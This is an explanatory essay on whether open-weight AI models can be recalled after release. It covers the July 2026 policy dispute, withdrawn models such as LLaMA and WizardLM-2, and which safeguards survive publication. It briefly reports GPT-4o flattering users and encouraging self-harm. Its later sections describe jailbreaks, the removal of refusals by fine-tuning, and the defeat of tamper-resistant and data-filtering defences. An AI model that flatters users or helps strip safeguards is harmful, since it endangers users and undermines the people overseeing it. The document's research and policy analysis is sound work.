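# Whether open-weight AI models can be recalled, and whether defenders need the capabilities attackers have

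## Open weights and the two arguments about them

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, change and run on their own machines. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. Once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, because copies are on computers it does not control. Critics of open release see this as a reason for caution with dangerous models. Supporters answer that the people who protect computer systems need capabilities comparable to those of attackers, and that open weights are the way to provide them. In July 2026, most of the large American AI companies took public positions on open release within a few days of each other, and both arguments appear in their statements.

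### What a developer publishes

A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. To set the weights, a training program feeds the model a very large amount of text, measures the error in its predictions, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. When training ends, the weights are an ordinary file. Kimi K3, the Chinese model that set off the July exchange, has 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, weights), according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes. That is far too much for a laptop, but a company that owns enough servers, or can afford to rent them, can run such a model without anyone's permission.

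The developer of a closed model keeps this file. Users send their text to the developer's servers and receive an answer, so the developer can filter or record each request, ban the sender, or quickly replace the model. Besides these external safeguards, the developer can build safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests or by leaving certain knowledge out of its training. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets it without the external safeguards and can alter the internal ones by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. The result is a derivative model, which its maker can also publish.

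Open-weight models are not quite "open source", though people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code, the instructions that programmers write and read, and anyone may use, study, change and share it. A programmer who suspects a flaw can find the line and correct it. A model's weights are unlabelled numbers, and nobody can yet read off from them everything the model will do. The developer may also keep the training data and code private, so that outsiders can run and adapt the model but cannot rebuild it. The National's *Nvidia, Microsoft and IBM among companies endorsing open AI models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It matters because supporters of open weights rely heavily on the history of open-source software. Some of that history does apply to open weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues,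 2026) points out that outside researchers could do safety research on a nearly leading model once the Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of its model R1. The analogy is weaker for repairs, because people who run open-source software generally want the corrected version, while someone who uses a model for attacks has no reason to install a safer one.

### Flaws, exploits and fixes

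Most of the dispute concerns computer security, where the terms vulnerability, exploit and patch recur. A vulnerability is a software flaw that can be used to break the software's security. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, also includes a broader definition, a weakness that someone can exploit or trigger to bad effect. Suppose a program copies whatever a visitor types into a space in memory with room for a hundred characters, and never checks the length. A visitor who types three hundred overwrites whatever is stored next to that space, and with carefully chosen characters may get the computer to run the visitor's own instructions. The missing check is the vulnerability, and the carefully chosen input is an exploit, which is a working attack that uses one or more vulnerabilities. A patch, or security fix, is a change to the program that adds the check, and it protects only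 the machines where someone has installed it.

The attacker and the defender here both have to find the missing check and understand what an overlong input would do. Their work differs only afterwards, when the attacker writes the exploit and the defender writes the fix. A model that is good at finding flaws is therefore useful to both, and it is hard to build one that only defenders could use.

### The exchange of July 2026

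The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 with open weights on 16 July. *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post* (Lichtenberg, 2026) ranks it among the most capable models anywhere. Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, accused Moonshot of building it by distillation, meaning training it on the outputs of an American model. Within days, Axios reported in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) that parts of the US administration were reviving plans to restrict Chinese open-weight models. More than 200 startups protested in a letter to Kratsios and the Commerce Secretary on 22 July, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*. The framework for new models that the White House settled on in August does not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework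 means for China* (2026).

Two days later, Nvidia published the letter that drew the attention, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Its 25 signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, the security company CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, the main site from which people download open-weight models. Most of the text is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights spare startups and universities the cost of training a model from scratch, create competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, fund shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

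The passage on security first concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". After release, the weights are "beyond the original developer's control", and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories still reject prohibition. They argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with "comparable capabilities" to detect, simulate and respond to threats, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. They add that closed models are not safe by default, because outsiders can break into or misuse them, and they can fail in ways that nobody outside the company detects. If everyone depends on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure.

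Google and OpenAI, which mostly sell access to closed models, had not signed by the Friday but did so over the weekend. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 names, including Amazon and SpaceX. Apple and Oracle are not on the list, but the absence people noticed was Anthropic's. Anthropic develops the Claude models and, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), was the only leading AI lab that declined to sign.

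Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in a post on Anthropic's website. He denies that the company has ever asked for a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than American ones, a risk he says is the same whether or not the weights are published. He also worries about misuse in cyberattacks or biological attacks, and about models that do not behave as their makers intend. He thinks open weights are potentially riskier in these cases, because guardrails and monitoring are very difficult to apply to them and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn". But he argues that forbidding American businesses to use them would not help, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would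 rather keep advanced chips from China, act against industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter but disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to capabilities necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and gives biology as his example. The word "necessarily" is his own; the signatories wrote only that open models "broaden defensive capability", which could be true even if those models broadened offensive capability more. So Amodei disputes a stronger claim than the signatories made, though they need something close to it for their argument to count against restrictions.

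Both sides reject a ban and say that decisions should rest on evidence, but they differ on when that evidence is needed. The letter calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants the risks measured before release. This difference is tolerable for a closed model, because the developer can still act after the first harm. Once an open-weight model has caused harm in use, the developer can no longer stop that harm by switching the model off.

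### Who gains from which position

Each side accused the other of arguing from financial self-interest. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) describes the interests involved. Nvidia sells chips, and each additional model in use increases demand for them. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that only they hold, so free models of nearly the same quality threatened their margins while both were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic had reached a valuation of $965 billion in May. It also had another grievance, since Kratsios had accused Moonshot of copying its model Fable. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, wrote that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition".

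Sacks's suspicion has some support. The New York Times reported, as summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. This does not directly contradict Amodei, because limits on chips and distillation restrict Chinese rivals without banning open weights. OpenAI's position is odder, because it also signed the letter.

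Anthropic had made an argument much like the letter's only weeks before. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*, the US government ordered the company on 12 June to bar foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide and protested that other models made the same capability widely available. About 100 security leaders complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The Next Web adds that Anthropic could have answered that it wanted to keep selling access to a model it controls, which is different from handing out a model that anyone can keep and alter forever. That distinction is sound, and it also suits Anthropic's business. The interests on both sides are a good reason to check the companies' factual claims, but we can't tell from them which claims are false.

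### The arguments as premises

The argument from irreversibility goes as follows.

1. Once the weights of a model are public, nobody can retrieve the copies.
2. The developer's safeguards do not survive release, because whoever has a copy can remove them.
3. Some dangers come to light only after release.
4. So developers should withhold some models, or test them first and publish only those that pass.

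The letter's signatories accept almost all of the first premise. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It had no such option with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading over three million times a month. The GPT-4o case also supports the third premise, since evaluators found the fault only after release. On the second premise, anyone who runs a model can trivially switch off the filters around it, but it is harder to tell whether safeguards inside the model are as fragile.

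These three premises also apply to a harmless model that writes recipes, so the conclusion requires two more: the danger must be serious, and the release must add to it. This added danger, called the marginal risk, comes from what people can do with the new model that they could not already do with existing models and tools. When Amodei asks for tests only of "sufficiently capable" models, he is trying to pick out the releases whose marginal risk could be large.

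The argument from defenders' access also has four steps.

1. Attackers have advanced AI capabilities, or will get them.
2. Defence against such attackers requires comparable capabilities.
3. Only open weights supply those capabilities to enough defenders.
4. A capability that both sides share helps defenders at least as much as attackers.

If all four premises are true, publishing capable models leaves computer systems at least as secure as before, and probably more secure, and a government that forbids it does harm. The first two premises appear in the letter almost word for word. The other two do not, at least not as strongly, but the conclusion does not follow without them.

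One objection to the claim that only open weights will do is that a developer could instead offer vetted access, in which only approved defenders can use a restricted closed model, as Anthropic does in its Project Glasswing. Nvidia, quoted by Axios, replies that defenders have to be able to inspect and adapt a model and run it on their own machines. Its supporters point to Hugging Face, which turned to open models after a breach that month because closed ones would not process its attack logs. The argument also needs its fourth step, because defenders could receive everything the letter asks for and still end up worse off if attackers received it too and made better use of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that tools for detecting vulnerabilities may also help malicious actors to find and exploit them, and that the balance between attack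 and defence can shift in ways that are hard to predict.

The first step, about what attackers have, depends on timing. If attackers already have a capability, publishing another model that has it adds little risk. If they would get it only because somebody published the weights, the release itself makes the premise true, so the premise can hardly justify the release. Much therefore depends on the capability lag, which is how long the best open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, puts the lag at "only several months". With a lag that short, a developer who withholds a model mostly just delays attackers' access to its capabilities, unless other developers withhold theirs too.

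The conclusions of the two arguments can both be true, although people usually present the arguments as rivals. Developers could be right to withhold some models and publish most. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that some models might enable acute misuse if their weights were open, even with safeguards, while others might hold back science or concentrate a great deal of power if they stayed closed. Developers would be right to publish a modest model that helps a hospital's two-person IT team read its logs, but they may well be right to withhold the first model anywhere to write working exploits without help. The arguments conflict only over a model that is dangerous enough for the first to apply and useful enough to defenders for the second, and a model that excels at finding software flaws is likely to be both.

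## What a recall would require, and what happened when weights were withdrawn

Recalling a released model means ending its use by stopping its distribution and disabling existing copies. Besides taking down the download page, the developer would have to reach everyone who holds a copy, disable those copies, deal with the derivative models made from them, and then show that nothing remains.

### The steps of a recall

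Closed models, cars and software certificates can all go through roughly these steps. A software certificate is a signed statement that a program comes from a particular company. If someone steals the key the company uses to sign its programs, the issuer adds the certificate to a public revocation list, and computers that check the list stop trusting programs signed with that key.

| Step | Closed model | Car | Software certificate |
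| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop new copies | The developer stops answering requests | The maker stops deliveries to dealers | The issuer stops vouching for the key |
| Reach every holder | Only the developer holds the weights | Registration records give the owners' addresses | Computers fetch the list of revoked certificates themselves |
| Disable existing copies | The developer shuts down its own servers | A dealer replaces the faulty part | The computer blocks the program or warns the user |
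| Deal with modified versions | Customers' versions run on the same servers | A modified car keeps its identification number | A modified program no longer matches its signature |
| Prove it | The developer checks its own machines | Dealers report each repair | Anyone can look the certificate up |

None of these recalls is perfect. Some car owners never answer the letter, and a computer that has been offline for a year has an old list. Switching off a closed model does not affect other models trained on its outputs, which is how Kratsios says Moonshot built Kimi K3. But each product has a register of owners, a switch, or a routine check. Anthropic needed only its own servers to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in June 2026. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic did this because it could not verify users'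 nationalities in real time.

The first and easiest step in recalling published weights is to delete the hosted copies. A developer can delete its own page in minutes, and a hosting site can delete copies that other users have uploaded. Neither can do much about copies shared over BitTorrent, where people send pieces of a file directly to one another without a central server holding it.

Reaching the holders is much harder, because people can usually download an open-weight model without giving their names. Hosting sites count downloads, but the developer cannot work out from a count who has the file now. One download may be copied to a thousand machines inside a company, or to a disk that somebody hands to a friend.

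Even if the developer knows who holds a copy of the weights, the holder can keep using the model, because it can run without an internet connection. The developer could write an expiry date into the program that loads the weights, but the holder could load them with a different program. The developer could also encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved machines, but then the model would not be open-weight.

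Derivative models make a recall harder. A hosting site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, but changing a single weight produces a different hash, and fine-tuning changes many. There can also be a very large number of derivatives. Alibaba's Qwen models have passed a billion downloads and form the base of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. That share does not account for derivatives that were never published.

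Finally, a recall would require proof that no copies remain. Nobody can provide it for a popular model, because nobody knows how many copies exist. A search of public sites can find surviving copies, but finding none wouldn't prove that they are all gone.

The US government reached the same conclusion in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications policy, wrote in *Public Safety*, a chapter of its report on open weights, that a release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed". It added that modifications may be difficult to monitor unless people upload the results publicly. The qualifier "feasibly" matters because a developer who deletes a model before anyone downloads it has recalled it completely. The agency said the same of all digital data on the internet. Film studios, for example, cannot retrieve pirated copies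 of a film, but they can make piracy less convenient.

### What happened to withdrawn models

The first big test of a recall began when Meta's language model LLaMA leaked. Meta had offered the model on 24 February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a licence that barred commercial use. The largest of its four versions had 65 billion parameters. A week after the release, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, a BitTorrent link to the entire package appeared on the message board 4chan, and users promptly put the model on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported the following week that Meta appeared to be filing takedown requests. By then, members of 4chan were claiming to run LLaMA on their own machines.

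One of those requests was a *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023), which a company acting for Meta sent to GitHub on 20 March about a single repository, llama-dl. The notice alleged that all or most of the repository's forks (copies made by other GitHub users) also infringed Meta's copyright, so GitHub applied it to the whole network of 403 repositories. Whether copyright covers numbers set by a training program is debatable, but GitHub could act on the complaint without settling that question.

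Meta could get hundreds of repositories removed with one letter, but it could not remove the copies on people's own disks or the BitTorrent link. The takedowns made LLaMA harder to find for people who looked only on the best-known sites, and they warned businesses that Meta regarded the leaked copies as illegal. In June, two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to ask about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Senator Hawley's office, records their complaint that the full model had appeared online within days, "available to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight".

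Meta had tried to choose who received LLaMA, whereas Microsoft published WizardLM-2 openly in April 2024 and withdrew it within hours. Its researchers had skipped a required test for toxicity, the tendency to produce abusive or offensive text. They apologised in a post quoted by Android Authority and said they were completing the test quickly. The technology news site 404 Media reported that by the time they deleted the model, several people had downloaded it and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. A list of duplicate copies also circulated in the WizardLM channel on the chat service Discord.

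OctoAI, a company that ran open-weight models for paying customers, had been just as quick. It says Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 almost as fast as OctoAI could launch it. OctoAI kept the model available, labelled it experimental, and published toxicity test results for it. After the deletion, Microsoft no longer distributed an untested model under its own name, but anyone who wanted the model could still get it. The stakes were low because Microsoft had only missed a test for offensive text, but it would have had no better way to get the copies back if it had discovered a dangerous ability.

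The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 was much older when its maker withdrew it. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, reported that the model's training data included images of child sexual abuse. The group wanted older versions of Stable Diffusion to disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet, as Fortune (2023) put it. David Thiel, who wrote the report, told Fortune that "legitimate platforms can stop offering versions of it for download". Companies could do this, though it falls short of a recall.

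Eight months later, in August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, which it had created, from Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Runway called this a "planned deprecation" of research models that it no longer maintained, and did not present it as a response to Stanford. Other copies had remained available throughout. The image-model site Civitai had also been hosting the model, according to IEEE Spectrum. On Hugging Face, a user named muhammad-mujtaba-ai, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 taken down*, advised others to use another one. The removal broke any program that fetched the model from its original page, until someone changed the address.

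Under pressure from payment processors, Civitai later announced a ban on models built to imitate real people, which users had used to make pornography without those people's consent. It told uploaders they would have a short period before it removed the models. Users organised an archive on Discord during that time, and 404 Media afterwards found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. Publicity helps a car recall because owners who hear of the fault bring their cars in for repair, but publicity about withdrawing weights gives people a reason to copy them before the deadline.

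The evidence from 2026 is thinner. 0dev's *Microsoft Removes Mage-Flow Models from Hugging Face*, a short unsigned post, reports that Microsoft took down the official pages of a 4-billion-parameter image model and that users responded by sharing mirrors. AI-Radar's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* describes a more successful attempt, in which the software project Heretic removed derivatives of Meta's Llama models after a legal notice from the company. Heretic could be reached by email and was willing to comply, but it could remove the derivatives only from repositories it controlled, so anyone who had already downloaded them could keep them.

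These cases probably make withdrawal look somewhat more hopeless than it is, because journalists write about deleted models when copies turn up and rarely hear of obscure ones deleted before anyone took an interest. But people download a model with unusual abilities in the first hour, so WizardLM-2 is a better guide than an obscure model to what would happen if its developer withdrew it.

### Whom partial measures stop

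Governments and companies can still make a published model harder to obtain, or harder to use legally. How much this helps depends on whom they are trying to stop. Much of the disagreement about a ban comes from people having different users in mind.

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the US government should ban models that fail a safety assessment, and he expects the ban to work reasonably well. He argues that people who want a banned model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. He thinks the model would then appeal to ordinary companies about as much as other goods on the dark web do. He also quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who takes the opposite view. Peng says published weights spread around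 the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate American users, while bad actors abroad would download the model anyway.

Both are right about the people they have in mind. A ban would deter a bank or a hospital, and would probably deter a curious teenager if the model vanished from the first page of search results. MacCarthy's claim that people would have to go through a hosting site or a cloud company does not fit LLaMA, which spread by BitTorrent to people who said they ran it at home. He compares his ban to gun control, but deleting a file, unlike confiscating a gun, may leave a thousand copies elsewhere. His other comparison, with copyright law, is closer. He also concedes that companies and data centres outside American jurisdiction are a real gap, and wants the United States to close it by cooperating with China.

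The weakest of these measures is the licence, which sets out what a downloader may do. Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* forbids spam, fake reviews and impersonation, among much else. It also withholds some rights altogether. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, it excludes Europeans from the models that handle images as well as text. A large European company will take that seriously because it has lawyers and can be sued, but a spammer won't. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that people had used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence explicitly prohibited. Some developers do not attempt such restrictions. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which is a few sentences long, lets anyone use, change and sell the model, and has no clause for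 withdrawing that permission.

**A US ban on Chinese models.** The proposals that alarmed the industry in July 2026 targeted companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration would examine Chinese open models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their makers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026). Lawfare described another proposal, which would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. The August framework left open models alone after release, but these measures would have greatly affected lawful use. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many models, according to the National Law Review. Most of those users are presumably ordinary developers looking for a cheap model, and a ban would stop them more reliably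 than it would stop anyone else.

A broader American licensing scheme might also conflict with the Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any scheme for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way.

An export control requires anyone sending a product or technology to a foreign recipient to get a licence first. When anyone can download a model's weights from a public page, officials have no transaction to approve. According to Just Security, controls on open models would force developers to check each recipient's identity, which would end open access, and would still do little about misuse inside the country. Khawam thinks export controls can reduce the risks of open weights, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints, the places a technology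 has to pass through.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have both written export controls that don't cover published model weights. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 controlled certain *closed* model weights, according to FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips*. The next administration never enforced the rule and rescinded it in November 2026. China proposed its controls on 16 October 2026. Companies would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model has at least two trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, or ranks among the world's leading models, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Kimi K3 is large enough to qualify. But the controls would not cover technology that is already public through open-source releases, a commerce ministry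 spokesperson said in Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

Under that exemption, Beijing does not try to control the copies of Kimi K3 that are already abroad, even though it has far more power over Moonshot than Washington has. It makes this exception despite justifying its draft by the danger that hostile groups could use the technology against critical infrastructure. The draft could have more effect on later models, but this is uncertain because the ministry promises automatic licences for open-source development. Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, writes only that it could complicate access from abroad to some Chinese models. ChinaTalk adds that the exemption gives companies an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final. Civitai's users likewise acted early when they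 heard that a ban was coming.

**Chips and cloud providers.** Running a very large model takes hardware, which can't be copied the way a file can. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would fill at least 35 of them, and most people can't run the full model at home. The smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, needs only about 7 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. MacCarthy's argument that users depend on cloud companies is therefore much stronger for Kimi K3 than it was for LLaMA.

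The barrier is lower than it looks, however. People can store each weight with fewer digits, which reduces accuracy somewhat but might halve the number of chips needed. They can also train a smaller model on the large one's answers. A criminal group or government agency that can afford to buy 35 chips, or rent them for an afternoon, faces no barrier. A cloud company could refuse such a customer if it knew what the customer was doing, but cloud companies don't ordinarily inspect the files on the computers they rent out.

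The American rule of 16 November 2026 on remote access to chips does not change this much. It requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that will give companies based in China, Russia and some 20 other countries more than a set amount of computing power. That amount is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), and 750 chips are more than 20 times what it takes to load Kimi K3. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from these countries must also identify their end users. The rule targets the training of new models, and The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026) expects it to hurt Chinese companies that train theirs in places like Malaysia and Thailand.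 It may reduce or delay Chinese open-weight models, as Amodei hopes chip restrictions will, but it will hardly affect someone who already has a published model and wants to run it for a few hours.

**Ageing.** A published model becomes less important as better ones appear, even without any restriction. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading models in May 2026, according to The National Law Review. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier. At that pace, a model that is remarkable at release will be fairly ordinary within a year or so, and will give an attacker little that others lack.

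The model itself does not get worse with age, though. If it could find a certain kind of software flaw when it was released, it can still find that flaw ten years later on any unpatched machine. People also don't always move to newer models. In 2023, Stanford named an old version of Stable Diffusion as the most popular model for generating explicit images, and ABC News describes that version as only lightly filtered. Its users may have cared more about the weak filter than about picture quality.

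### What is irreversible

Once other people have copies of a model, neither its developer nor a government can make sure that all of them are gone, and each remaining copy can do whatever the model could do at release. Legal notices can make copies harder to get, because the large hosting sites respond to them, although a small model will remain fairly easy to find for people who know where to ask. A government can end a model's legal commercial use within its jurisdiction, and companies will mostly obey. Even without a recall, the relative advantage the model gives its users shrinks, but only as fast as other people get better models and use them.

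## Which safeguards survive publication

Nobody can recall the copies of a published model, so a safeguard survives publication only if it is in the file people download and stays there when they modify the file. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* sorts the available measures into safeguards inside the model, tools that run around the model, and procedures such as external audits or staged release.

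### Filters, monitoring and account bans

These external safeguards depend on control of the servers, so they stop working once the model is published. The developer can no longer block individual requests, or look across many requests to find and close an account that asks for the parts of an attack one at a time. As *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out, access rules fail too, because anyone can download the model.

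A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights, but an attacker can run the model without it. The French company Mistral released a filter called Shieldstral, a small open-weight model that checks text and images against rules written in plain language, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A school that offers its pupils a chatbot will probably want something like it, and the UK AI Security Institute considers such tools useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse.

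Some developers publish models with few safeguards against misuse. The Next Web reports that when the non-profit SaferAI tested Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and dual-use biology (biology that can serve medicine or weapons), the model refused none of the tasks. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test.

### Refusals

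A model's refusal behavior is published with its weights, but fine-tuning can remove it. OpenAI's researchers did this to gpt-oss before its release in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0% while the model kept its scores on general tests.

Refusals are fragile because they affect when a model uses its knowledge but leave that knowledge in the weights. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* makes the same point about the company's own refusals and filters. An attacker has to find wording that gets past these safeguards on a closed model, but can remove the refusals from an open one or download a copy from someone who already has. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) reports that hundreds of versions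 of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release. So refusals in a published model stop people who use the official version and don't look for another, which gives some protection against impulsive misuse but very little against a determined attacker.

### Flaws that come to light later

Closed models also have many flaws. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can retrain their models or add filters on their own servers. Every customer's next request then goes to the repaired version, whether or not the customer agrees to the change or knows about it.

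The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version, but each holder decides whether to switch. If the flaw hurts the people who run the model, for example by giving them wrong doses for a common drug, most will want the repair once they hear about it. Even they may wait, because a clinic that has fine-tuned the old version must fine-tune and test the new one. Attackers will keep the old version. The UK AI Security Institute still advises developers to withdraw a harmful model and offer a safer replacement, since this slows the model's spread and makes it obsolete sooner.

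A safeguard in an open-weight model therefore has to work on the day of release and keep working against attacks invented later.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Researchers have tried to train models so that their internal safeguards withstand fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented one such method, usually called TAR, for restricting knowledge about weapons and preserving refusals. TAR's developers claimed that it was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried.

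Two other groups then attacked TAR and found that it struggled to resist fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). That paper left TAR out of its own comparison partly for this reason.

The same thing has happened to other defences. Their inventors often report that a model withstands thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues write that the best result they know of against outside attackers is several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights. In *TamperBench*, Hossain (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and varied the settings of each attack to find the most effective ones. The defences that developers add after a model's main training largely failed.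 An inventor who tries one version of an attack may miss the version that succeeds.

### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to stop models from learning dangerous material in the first place. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model got the complete data. For the others, the researchers removed text on subjects such as engineering viruses. A program first searched every document for terms from a list and flagged those that contained enough of them, which were fewer than 10% of the total. In the stricter version, the researchers removed every flagged document. In the milder version, they used a small language model to check the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. This check took less than 1% of the computing power used for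 training.

The researchers measured the effect with exam questions on subjects close to bioweapons but harmless in themselves. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original multiple-choice exam, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and added a harder version in which the model does not see the options side by side. On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

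The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text about the filtered-out subjects. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, lasting more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. One of those defences, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles, so a company could remove it by accident while adapting a model to its own documents. Fine-tuning on the same articles did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

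Stephen Casper, one of the two lead researchers, told the University of Oxford that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. The attack used about 0.06% as much text as the original training and took 17 hours on two Nvidia chips. The researchers acknowledge in the paper that this is not very much, and that anyone who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands more. They hoped that attackers would struggle to find good training text. The harmless exam and its accompanying documents had cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble. By 2026 several of the same researchers sounded less sure. In their survey, Casper and colleagues write that such an attack might cost only tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how much of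 a barrier the training text would be.

A later experiment suggests that the protection is much weaker. *DETER* (2026) used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, in models of up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one after fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical text. When the researchers also trained the model not to predict medical text during its original training, matching the unfiltered model took about 2.1 million tokens, some twenty times as many but still only 0.01% of the text in its original training.

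One filtered model resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, while another gave way after 100,000. The models and subjects differ, but the way researchers measured recovery probably matters more. O'Brien and colleagues used exam questions, which test knowledge of particular facts. The *DETER* experiment measured how well a model predicts the next words of medical articles, and a model can improve at that by learning their vocabulary and style. The second result therefore doesn't show that someone could restore knowledge of bioweapons with a few hundred pages of text. A claim that a model resists fine-tuning means little without knowing what the researchers counted as recovery.

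Filtering training data fails if someone supplies the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote a thousand questions from the summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary attached. The filtered models did well when given the summary. Circuit breaking helped by making models worse at using the attached text, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and attached text together.

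O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it without a model, so the model adds little. That seems right for a question whose answer is in a single paragraph. It is less convincing for a project that involves finding, comparing and combining forty papers, because a model that does this well saves a lot of work. But a model that knows nothing about the subject may search badly, as people do outside their own field. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

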